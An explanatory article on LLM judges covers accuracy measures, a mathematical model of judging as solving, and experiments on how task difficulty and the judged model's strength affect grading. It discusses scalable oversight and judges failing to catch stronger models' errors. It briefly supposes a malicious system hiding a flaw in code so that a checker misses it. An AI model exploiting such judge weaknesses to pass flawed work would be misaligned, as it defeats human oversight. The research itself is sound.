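# LLM judges: how accuracy depends on judge capability and task difficulty

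## What an LLM judge does and how its accuracy is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that grades or compares answers from other models or from people. Developers often use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and no simple program can mark an essay, a proof or a piece of medical advice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three uses: measuring how well a model performs, improving a model during training, and building datasets. A judge's mistake in a benchmark (a standard test set) misstates a score, but in training, where a model is rewarded for answers the judge accepts, it can teach the model to repeat errors the judge misses.

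A judge's accuracy depends on how hard the task is for it, and may also depend on whether the model whose answers it grades is weaker or stronger than the judge. Studies often do not separate these two factors, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Grading formats

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a math problem in which Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. He pays $100 + $90 + $90 = $280. Suppose one model answers $280 and another answers $295.

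In absolute grading, which some papers call pointwise, the judge gets the question and a single answer, such as $295, and returns "right" or "wrong", or a score. Zheng and colleagues prompt the judge for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't include the true total, so this is also reference-free grading, in which the judge must work out for itself whether $295 is correct.

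In pairwise grading, the judge sees both answers and picks the better one or, in some studies, declares a tie. It can choose correctly without being sure of the total, as long as it finds $280 more likely than $295. The order of the answers can affect its verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their positions, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Careful researchers therefore run each comparison in both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie or an error. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), also describes judges that rank a longer list of answers or select from it. Researchers can combine many pairwise verdicts into one rating per model, usually with Bradley–Terry scores.

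Reference-based grading adds the correct answer, $280, to the prompt. The judge no longer needs to do the sum and only has to notice that 295 is not 280. Even so, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that many judges sometimes marked an answer wrong when it repeated the reference word for word.

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. For the bookshop sum, it might award one point for each of the three subtotals and one for the total. An answer that says "100 + 90 + 90 = 295" would then earn three of the four points. How much a rubric helps the judge depends on its wording. The criterion "States a total of $280" gives the judge the correct total, while "the total is correct" leaves the judge to do the arithmetic. Both absolute and pairwise grading can use a rubric or a reference.

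In 2023, GPT-4 was asked to judge two wrong answers to this sum, $115 and $295. It wrote out 100 + 90 + 90 = 295 and declared $295 correct. When asked the question separately, it gave the correct answer, $280. So a model that can solve a problem can still fail to do so when it is shown a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, presenting the answers in both orders, for a total of twenty gradings per prompt. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 gradings with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written earlier without seeing the answers. The drop is large, although twenty gradings is a small sample.

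### Measures of accuracy

A judge can make two kinds of error: it can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is their mean:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average.

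Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead when most answers are correct or most are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate, even though its verdicts carry no information. Its TPR is 1 and its TNR is 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A judge that accepts 80% of the correct answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones has a lower plain accuracy, 80%, but a higher balanced accuracy, 0.8.

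Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why the balanced measure also suits the job that judges mostly do, which is comparing models. If a model's true pass rate is x, the pass rate that the judge reports is

reported rate = TPR · x + (1 − TNR) · (1 − x)

The difference between two models' reported pass rates equals the difference between their true pass rates multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For the judge with 80% TPR and 80% TNR, this factor is 0.6, so a ten-point lead shrinks to six points. Two models with true pass rates of 70% and 60%, for example, get reported rates of 62% and 56%. In a simulation of 100,000 such comparisons, Collot and colleagues found that in 75% of cases, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy selected the one that ranked models best, compared with 68% for plain accuracy.

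That calculation assumes that the judge has the same TPR and TNR for both models, which may not be true. If a judge misses more of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's, the reported gap is no longer just a scaled-down version of the true gap, and no single measure of the judge's quality can correct it. Thakur and colleagues saw a similar problem in a small judge, Gemma 2B, which scored some models higher than human graders did and others much lower.

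A real set of verdicts makes the measures more concrete. *Beyond Case Law* compares an LLM judge with human raters on answers to legal questions, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports these shares of all cases:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Judge and humans agree in 88.3% of cases. The TPR is 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85, the TNR is 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.97, and the balanced accuracy is 0.91. The judge is strict, and nearly all its errors are rejections of answers that the humans passed, often because the answer was sound but underspecified. As a result, it passes 62.1% of answers while the humans pass 72.0%, a gap of about ten points despite the high agreement.

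When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, studies often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct answers score 9 and 6, and two wrong ones score 7 and 3. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75. A judge that gives every answer an 8 has an AUC of 0.5. Like balanced accuracy, the AUC does not depend on what share of the answers is correct. It also does not depend on the pass mark, so a judge with a perfect AUC can still accept every wrong answer. This happens if the judge gives every correct answer a 9 and every wrong one a 7, and the pass mark is 5.

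Pairwise tests with one correct and one wrong answer in each pair are balanced by construction, so plain accuracy works and chance is normally 50%. But if a study presents each pair in both orders and counts contradictions as errors, a judge that guessed at random each time would get only 25%.

### Two senses of a weak judge

Studies of judges vary the judge's capability, the difficulty of the task, and the ability of the model being judged. The judge and the judged model are usually measured by their solve rates on the same tasks, meaning the share that each answers correctly by itself. A task's difficulty is measured by how rarely a set of models solves it.

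A judge is weak for the task if it solves few of the problems it grades, and weaker than the judged model if it solves fewer of them than that model does. A judge can be either one without the other. On school arithmetic, a judge that solves 95% of the questions is weaker than a model that solves 99%, but it is hardly weak for the task. A judge that solves 20% of a set of olympiad problems is weak for the task, even if the model it grades solves only 5%.

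Experiments can easily confuse the effect of question difficulty with the effect of the capability gap between the judge and the judged model. Harder questions lower the judge's solve rate and usually the judged model's too, along with the share of correct answers. Using a stronger judged model on the same questions doesn't change the judge's solve rate, but it changes which wrong answers the judge grades, since a stronger model's mistakes tend to fall on the harder questions. The judge's TNR can then drop even though the judge behaves the same way on any given question. To isolate the effect of the gap, an experiment has to compare answers to the same questions, or at least to equally hard ones.

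The most important case for safety is a judge weaker than the model it judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes research on scalable oversight as the design of protocols by which a weaker system, whether a person or a model, can reliably supervise a stronger one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) considers human supervisors of systems that may outperform them at most of the relevant skills. Since no AI system at the time broadly exceeded human abilities, the paper proposed studying the problem by "sandwiching". Ordinary people supervise a model on tasks where it is more capable than they are but less capable than experts, and the experts check the result only at the end. Experiments with LLM judges often copy this arrangement, with a small model in place of the ordinary people and an answer key in place of the experts.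 According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there was no documented case as of October 2026 of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Agreement with human preferences

LLM judges became more common after a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, the first systematic test of the idea. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with one another in 81%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The higher figures were the headline result, and they made GPT-4 look like a cheaper substitute for human graders.

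GPT-4 was a good judge of human preferences on MT-Bench, but this result does not establish that it is accurate on hard questions. A judge that copied every human verdict would reach 100% agreement but repeat every human mistake. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people do make mistakes as tasks get harder. For example, a crowdworker short of time cannot check a proof or a program, and may prefer the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. Many of the MT-Bench comparisons were also easy. GPT-4 agreed with the humans about 70% of the time when the models being compared were similar in quality, and agreement rose towards 100% as the difference in quality grew.

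Tan and colleagues therefore built a test that doesn't rely on human preferences. They took difficult questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, and paired a correct response with a wrong one. On the 350 pairs, GPT-4o as judge picked the correct response 57% of the time with the better of two prompts. The best judge they tried, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, reached 81%. The pairs are especially hard for GPT-4o because they come from questions it answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. Still, the best of the other models without extended reasoning reached only 64%.

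### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that a judge must be able to solve a task to grade answers to it. Someone who cannot add up the bookshop bill, for example, cannot tell whether $280 or $295 is correct. Tan and colleagues built their test on a version of this idea, which also appears in the mathematical model that treats judging as solving the task and comparing results. The researchers also checked the idea directly by having the judges solve the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly.

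Equal percentages don't mean equal skill here, because many of the questions had up to ten options, so a blind guess at the solution succeeds far less often than a blind choice between two responses. Judging and solving accuracy also differed within subjects. GPT-4o scored 75% at judging and 59% at solving in mathematics, but 60% at judging and 74% at solving in coding.

The opposite intuition is that checking is easier than solving. As Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a sudoku takes a long time to fill in and a moment to check. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's safety strategy, gives this principle as a reason to hope that people can supervise AI systems that do research. One of its examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes more than a thousand hours to write and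 perhaps twelve to review, yet review committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. That figure supports the principle less than it seems to, because it again measures agreement rather than accuracy, and because the conference rejects most papers, so two committees deciding at random would already agree more than half the time.

Wei and the OpenAI essay both acknowledge that checking work is not always easier than doing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is as hard as adding them, and Wei thinks that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The OpenAI essay adds a more worrying case, in which whoever produced the work wants the checker to fail. A malicious system could hide a flaw in code, and finding it might then be harder than rewriting the code from scratch.

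How easily a judge can check an answer seems to depend largely on what the answer contains. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking at each row, column and box, even without knowing how to solve the puzzle. But if an answer is just "$295", the only way to check it is to do the sum. Most answers that LLM judges grade are somewhere in between, with some working that the judge can follow and some claims that it has to know or derive.

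If grading an answer requires solving the question, a judge's accuracy should follow its own solve rate and fall to chance on questions it cannot answer, regardless of how capable the judged model is. If checking an answer is easier than solving the question, a judge should stay well above chance on those questions, and a weaker model might be able to supervise a stronger one.

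## A mathematical model of judging as solving

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a short mathematical model of the idea that grading requires solving. The researchers were studying software that improves an AI agent by rewriting its instructions, keeping a rewrite only if it raises the agent's score on test questions. Computing that score normally takes an answer key. They wanted to know when an LLM judge could replace the key, and whether a developer could find out before relying on the judge.

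### The assumptions and the formula

The solver model covers absolute, reference-free grading of questions with a single correct answer. Each question has k possible answers. A multiple-choice question with four options has k = 4, and free text is the limit in which k grows without bound. The model makes three assumptions:

- The judge silently works out its own solution, and the answer in front of it has no influence on the result. The solution is correct with probability c, the judge's competence.
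- When the judge's solution is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
- The judge accepts an answer that matches its own solution and rejects any other.

Suppose the answer under review is correct. The judge accepts it exactly when its own solution is correct too, so the true positive rate is c. If the answer is wrong, the judge accepts it only if it has made the same mistake. It makes some mistake with probability 1 − c, and one mistake in k − 1 is the matching one. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is therefore

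FPR = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

When a judge gives only two verdicts, identical verdicts are ties, and the AUC works out at ½(1 + TPR − FPR), the same as balanced accuracy. Substituting the two rates gives

AUC = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

With four options, a judge with c = 0.25 accepts 25% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.5. A judge with c = 0.6 accepts 60% of correct answers and 13% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.73. On free-text questions, the same judge reaches 0.8 because two independent wrong answers almost never match. Nearly all its errors are then rejections of correct answers that it didn't find. This fits a result in *Variation in Verification* (2025), where harder problems lowered judges' true positive rates but had no consistent effect on their true negative rates.

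The formula does not include the judged model's ability. A judge with c = 0.6 has the same AUC whether the judged model solves 30% of the questions or 90%. The judge's own ability at the task therefore affects AUC, but being weaker than the judged model makes no difference by itself. The judged model can affect AUC only if one of the assumptions fails.

### Shared errors and the chance threshold

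The assumption most likely to fail is that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly. Language models learn from similar text and often fall for the same wrong option. Chen and colleagues therefore also work with a shared-error rate, ρ, which they call the collusion rate: the share of the wrong answers under review that match the judge's own solution. It takes the place of (1 − c)/(k − 1) as the false positive rate, so that

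AUC = ½(1 + c − ρ)

For a judge with c = 0.6 and four options, evenly spread mistakes give ρ = 0.13 and an AUC of 0.73. If ρ is 0.4 instead, the AUC drops to 0.6. This judge can't have a higher ρ, because it is wrong only 40% of the time and all of its mistakes would already match the wrong answer it is judging. A less competent judge can do worse than chance. With c = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the AUC is 0.45, even though the judge solves 40% of the questions and would get only 25% by guessing.

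A useful judge needs competence above 1/k, but that is not sufficient. The formula puts the AUC above 0.5 only if c is greater than ρ. If shared errors are at least as common as they would be with evenly spread mistakes, then ρ is at least (1 − c)/(k − 1), so c must exceed that value too, which simplifies to c > 1/k. A judge with c above 1/k can still have an AUC below 0.5, because ρ can be larger than c. Random noise in the judge's scores moves the AUC towards 0.5 but not past it, so Chen and colleagues treat their original formula as an upper limit on what a judge with a given c can achieve.

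The ceiling depends on that condition about ρ. A judge whose mistakes systematically differ from the judged model's could have a lower ρ and exceed the ceiling. Free text does not guarantee a ρ of zero, because two models can make the same common mistake, such as answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia.

### How question difficulty inflates the AUC

In most datasets, correct answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones from hard questions. A judge that never read the answers and scored them only by how easy the questions seemed would still tend to give correct answers higher scores.

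*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a score that has a high AUC but doesn't separate correct from wrong answers to the same question. The paper studies how certain a model is of its own words, but the arithmetic applies to any score. An easy question and a hard question have ten answers each. Nine of the answers to the easy question are correct, and one of the answers to the hard question is. Every answer to the easy question scores 1, and every answer to the hard question scores 0. There are 100 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. In 81 of them, the correct answer is to the easy question and the wrong one is to the hard question, so the correct answer scores higher. Another 18 pairs are ties between answers to the same question, and in the remaining pair the wrong answer scores higher. Counting each tie as half, the AUC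 is 0.9.

The general relation, as Bulut (2026) writes it in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, is

pooled AUC = λ · (within-question AUC) + (1 − λ) · (between-question AUC)

where λ is the share of pairs whose two answers belong to the same question. In the example λ is 0.18. In a study with only one answer per question λ is zero, and however high the pooled AUC is, difficulty alone could have produced it. Bulut also shows how large the effect can be in practice. He rebuilt a published method that reads a model's internal state after four tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts whether its solution will be correct. The method had an AUC of 0.849 across questions and 0.496 within them.

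Mixing easy and hard questions also raises the pooled AUC of a judge that does read the answers. Suppose half of a set of free-text questions are easy, and the judge and the judged model each solve 90% of them. The other half are hard, and the judge solves 30% while the judged model solves 10%. The judge's average c is 0.6, so the formula gives an AUC of 0.8. But 90% of the judged model's correct answers are to easy questions, which the judge usually solves, so the judge's true positive rate is 0.84 and the pooled AUC is 0.92.

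Chen and colleagues remove this effect by pairing each correct answer only with wrong answers to the same question. Any part of the score that depends only on the question is then the same for both answers and cancels out. In the last example, the within-question AUC is 0.8, as it should be.

The method needs several answers to each question and drops questions that the judged model always or never gets right. Questions with a more even mix of right and wrong answers contribute more pairs, so the result mostly describes the judge on questions of medium difficulty for the judged model. Those questions are harder when the judged model is stronger, which can still lower the AUC.

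### Tests of the model

Chen and colleagues tested the model on answers that Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave during real runs of the instruction-rewriting software. They recorded the judge's scores but used the answer key to choose which rewrites to keep, so the scores did not affect which answers the judge saw next. In an early version of the experiment, they showed the judge only the letter of the chosen option, without its text, so they found no signal.

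To estimate c, the researchers had each judge answer the questions itself. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Task | Judge | Solve rate | Ceiling from the formula | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Claude Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
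| GPQA Diamond, 4 options | Claude Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| GPQA Diamond, 4 options | Claude Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

Sonnet solved 27% of the mathematics questions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and its verdicts were no better than chance. On factual questions it was useful, but less so than its pooled AUC of 0.855 suggests, because 0.12 of that came from question difficulty.

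Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but was clearly worse at judging the answers, which Haiku itself had written. Its AUC of 0.634 is almost exactly what the formula with ρ gives for a judge that repeats all its own mistakes, although noisy scores could also have lowered the AUC.

Haiku on GPQA is the only case that exceeded the ceiling. Haiku gave one answer to each question, so only the pooled AUC is available, and the paper suggests that difficulty inflated it. By the paper's own formula, however, difficulty can explain little of the excess. On four-option questions, its effect falls to zero as the judged model's accuracy approaches 75%. Haiku's accuracy was 71%, so difficulty could add at most about 0.03 to the AUC of a judge that fits the mathematical model. The paper's other explanation, that seeing an answer and its reasoning may help a judge solve the question,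 seems more promising. The judge's c while grading would then be higher than its solve rate, and a c of 0.69 would be enough to explain the excess.

The researchers repeated the test with four judges from other developers, computing only pooled AUCs. In mathematics, the judges solved 8% to 21% of the questions and had AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57. Evenly spread mistakes could not produce AUCs as low as the lowest of these, which suggests shared errors. On factual questions, the judges solved 33% to 80% and had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. Two of them exceeded their ceilings, but by less than the 0.12 to 0.19 that difficulty had added on this task in the main experiment. On GPQA, three small judges solved 26% to 42% of the questions, above the 25% threshold, but still graded at chance (AUCs of 0.47 to 0.55). The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-flash, solved 73% and had an AUC of 0.76, whereas in mathematics it solved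 8% and had an AUC of 0.31.

A judge's published benchmark score can be a poor estimate of c. Sonnet got 84% of the GPQA questions it finished right. It often reached its output limit before giving an answer, mostly on questions it could not solve, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to 62.6%. On similar questions from a newer and less widely circulated set, it solved 54.7%. That further drop may partly reflect memorised benchmark answers and partly a difference between the two sets. Using 0.84 for c would put the ceiling at 0.89, well above the 0.735 that Sonnet achieved. The paper gives the difference between solving and grading as a third reason why benchmark scores overstate competence, but if seeing an answer helps the judge, that difference would make the scores understate it.

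In a small experiment, the researchers let judges decide which rewrites to keep, after first testing whether each judge's within-question AUC was reliably above 0.5. On factual questions, the judge that passed this screen never accepted a harmful rewrite, but its false-reject rate was 0.44. A judge that failed had a false-accept rate of 0.33. In mathematics, a judge that failed had a false-accept rate of 0.5, and the agent's final score was 0.238, compared with 0.350 when rewrites were accepted at random.

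The screen did not predict the final score on factual questions. The agent scored 0.825 with the judge that passed, 0.842 with the judge that failed, 0.875 with random choices and 0.908 with the answer key. Each condition had only two or three runs, so only the difference in the kinds of error is informative.

### Judges that commit to a solution first

Most LLM judges read the answer before they have a solution of their own, which breaks the assumption that the answer has no influence. For example, GPT-4 accepted a wrong total for the bookshop bill. In the solver model, ρ is higher when the answer pulls the judge's solution toward it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites an experiment that measured this effect. Judges accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when they reasoned step by step with the answer in view, but 1.2% when they had to commit to their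 own solution first and then accept only a matching answer.

A judge of the second kind comes close to the solver model, and Gozel tested one in a search for high-scoring programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in rounds, and the search kept those that scored best on a set of visible tests and with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed which programs worked. One task was to merge overlapping intervals. With an ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. When Opus wrote its own solution first, no programs did so in either run. On a second task, reading durations such as "2h 30m", Opus's own solution was wrong, and committing to it raised the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

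Opus solved the interval task in only one of three separate attempts, so its good result there was partly luck. When a judge reuses one solution for every candidate, any mistake in that solution affects all its verdicts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the same task in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Competence, as the mathematical model defines it, depends on both the judge and the task, and a larger or more expensive judge isn't always more competent.

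The matching rule also fails when a developer makes a judge strict. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a judge with a pass mark so high that it accepted only 35% of answers. It rejected many correct answers, though in 67% to 81% of those cases, depending on the judged model, it could answer the question correctly itself. Such errors can't occur under the solver model, where a judge rejects a correct answer only when its own solution is wrong.

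### Where checking is easier than solving

The solver model can underestimate a judge that checks answers without solving the question itself. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes more work than multiplying 83 by 97 to check that pair. A judge that never finds the factors itself has c = 0, so the model gives it an AUC of 0.5 in free text. But the judge can grade every proposed pair correctly by multiplying, which gives an AUC of 1. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and restrict the model to questions where the judge has no rubric, no outside evidence and no quick local check, such as looking at the units or at one step of a proof.

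Factoring is one of many such problems. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, adds differential equations. Solving one can take ingenuity, but checking a solution only requires substituting it into the equation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) connects these cases with NP, the class of problems for which extra information, called a certificate, makes a solution quick to check. For a number that is not prime, the factors are the certificate.

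An incomplete check can help a judge more than considerable skill at solving. A judge that cannot solve any of the questions might still have a test, such as checking the units, that rejects half of the wrong answers and no correct ones. If it accepts every answer that passes, its true positive rate is 1, its false positive rate is 0.5 and its AUC is 0.75. That is slightly better than the 0.73 of the judge that solves 60% of four-option questions and has no such test.

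Wei argues that people can create this kind of asymmetry by doing work in advance. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but a judge with a thorough set of test cases can run it instead. Judges can also learn to write and run code themselves. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training them to do this improved absolute grading by up to 6.4% and pairwise grading by up to 7.7%.

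However, the tests have to be thorough. In Gozel's interval task, a typical faulty program merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. It passed every visible test because none included a case where a correct program would behave differently. The judge found the faulty line and described what it did, but praised the line.

Proofs offer another kind of check, since a judge can follow a proof that it could not have written. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) makes this easier by splitting a proof into blocks with stated premises and conclusions, so that the judge only has to decide whether each conclusion follows. But even a low error rate per step matters in a long proof. If a judge assesses each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will wrongly flag at least one step in a correct 200-step proof 87% of the time. In *Stress-Testing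 the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), four leading models checked 50 long proofs with an average of 215.5 nested sub-proofs each. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was right about 69%, while calling every proof correct would have scored 82%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) points out that proofs in ordinary prose also contain unstated assumptions and leaps, and a judge that has to fill a gap must do part of the solving itself.

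Breaking an answer into steps doesn't help a judge that lacks the knowledge to assess them. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model defend its answer as three to five separate claims while a second model questioned them. On GPQA, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the questioner, 84% of the answers it accepted without revision were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the difference vanished or reversed for weaker pairs of models.

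For simple facts, a judge may recognise an answer that it cannot recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight small models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell true statements of a fact from false ones before they could produce the fact themselves. For a while, their judgments were well above chance even though they almost never produced the fact. A solve rate near zero would badly understate such a model's accuracy as a judge. However, when the models were retrained on a changed fact, they still accepted the old answer even though they gave the new one when asked.

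Even within one task, some checks are harder than others. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, used logic puzzles in which a single clue refutes one wrong answer, while refuting another takes a combination of 4 to 16 clues. Simulated users insisted on these wrong answers to eight LLMs with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models accepted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when one clue could refute it and 29.7% of the time when refuting it took several. Similarly, anyone can check in a few minutes that a website works, which is one of Wei's examples of an easy check. Checking that it has no security flaw is much harder, because that requires ruling out everything an attacker might try.

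The solver model fits best when the answer contains nothing to check, such as a multiple-choice option or the bare "$295" for the bookshop bill. Wei also puts some data-processing programs in this group, since following someone else's code can take as long as writing it. Other answers are harder to check than to produce. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years of study. A judge's solve rate on questions about diets with known effects would be weak evidence of its ability to judge that proposal.

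## Experiments in which judges grade answers without a key

According to the solver model, a judge's accuracy depends on how often it can solve the question itself, and the judged model's strength matters only if the two make the same mistakes. *Variation in Verification* tests both claims using 15 models, each as both solver and judge. Fourteen are open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other is GPT-4o. The questions, drawn from 12 benchmarks, were 2,347 mathematics problems, from primary-school sums to olympiad level; 1,196 college-level knowledge questions with up to ten options; and 901 reasoning questions, mostly with three or four options.

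Each model attempted each question 64 times. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the average solve rate across all 15 models. For each question, each judge graded eight answers from each model, half of them correct where possible. The judge had no answer key and wrote an explanation ending with "correct" or "incorrect".

### Hard questions and rejected correct answers

When the researchers sorted the questions into four equal groups by difficulty, the true positive rate rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, in every subject and model family. The true negative rate had no clear trend. Judges thus tended to fail on hard questions by rejecting correct answers.

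The main reason seems to be that judges often work out their own solution and compare the answer with it. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the same colour, and returning either of those two restores the match, so the probability is 1/3. The small model Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as judge, counted only one particular ball as restoring the match, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

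The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations to find out how common this was. In 39.1% of its false rejections on hard questions, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution, and the share was smaller on easier questions. Wrong solutions are therefore a large cause of false rejections, but not the only one.

Some of the hardest questions also have a debatable key. One gives the premise that platypuses are mammals, and the task is to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The key is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a mammal that is also a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B marked "uncertain" wrong because it judged the answer to be "no", as many people would.

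On the hardest reasoning questions, balanced accuracy fell below the chance level of 0.5. This can happen under the solver model. If a question has three options and the judge never finds the right one, it rejects every correct answer and only half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25. With ten options the figure is 0.44, and with free-text answers it is 0.5. Scores fell below chance only on the reasoning questions, which have the fewest options.

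A developer without an answer key can't measure difficulty by solve rates, so the researchers also estimated it by asking Qwen2.5-3B each question eight times and measuring how much its answers disagreed. Difficulty had the same effect on the true positive rate with this estimate.

### Strong models and accepted wrong answers

The judged model's strength also mattered, contrary to the simplest version of the solver model. The researchers used only questions that every judged model got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per question from each, so the judge's own ability to solve the questions was the same for every judged model.

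In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. For nearly all judges and in all three subjects, the share of wrong answers rejected (the true negative rate) fell as the answering model got stronger, while the share of correct answers accepted (the true positive rate) rose slightly. Qwen3-235B, a judge far larger than the 14 open models, showed the same trend in mathematics, so the problem isn't limited to judges weaker than the model they grade.

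Weak models often make errors that a judge can see without solving the problem. In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and gave the probability as 1. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction. GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic slips and missing final answers, and found fewer of them in the answers of stronger models. When a strong model is wrong, it more often makes one mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasons consistently from it.

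Shared mistakes could in principle have the same effect, but under the solver model, a judge that accepts 83% of wrong answers must itself fail at least 83% of these questions. Faulty keys could also make the fall look steeper, because a strong model's answer may be right even when it doesn't match a faulty key, and the judge would then be right to accept it.

Telling Qwen2.5-72B to solve the problem before grading did not remove the trend. The judge could see the answer it was grading while it solved the problem, unlike a judge that has to commit to its own solution first.

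An earlier study, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in pairwise grading. Judges saw two answers to a mathematics question and had to say whether both, one or neither was correct. When exactly one was correct, accuracy sometimes approached 100% if the correct answer came from the stronger model, but was often below 20% if it came from the weaker one. The researchers concluded that judges favour stronger models even when those models are wrong. They suspected that writing style plays a part, and could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features such as sequences of parts of speech.

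However, this comparison does not hold the questions fixed. A question that a strong model gets wrong and a weak model gets right is unusual, and the judge may well get it wrong too. *Variation in Verification* avoids this problem by comparing wrong answers to the same questions.

A judge used as a filter therefore helps weaker models more. On fairly easy mathematics questions, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong, the gap was 2.5 points.

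### How much a more capable judge helps

Across all questions, judges' balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with their solve rate. The correlation was strongest, above 0.9, on questions of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts. On hard questions, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics and barely changed with the judge's solve rate in the other subjects.

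The solver model gives a ceiling of ½ + c/2 for a judge with competence c on free-text questions. Comparing this with some of the approximate results in mathematics shows how much of their competence the judges used:

| Attempts correct, all models | Judge | Solve rate | Ceiling | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
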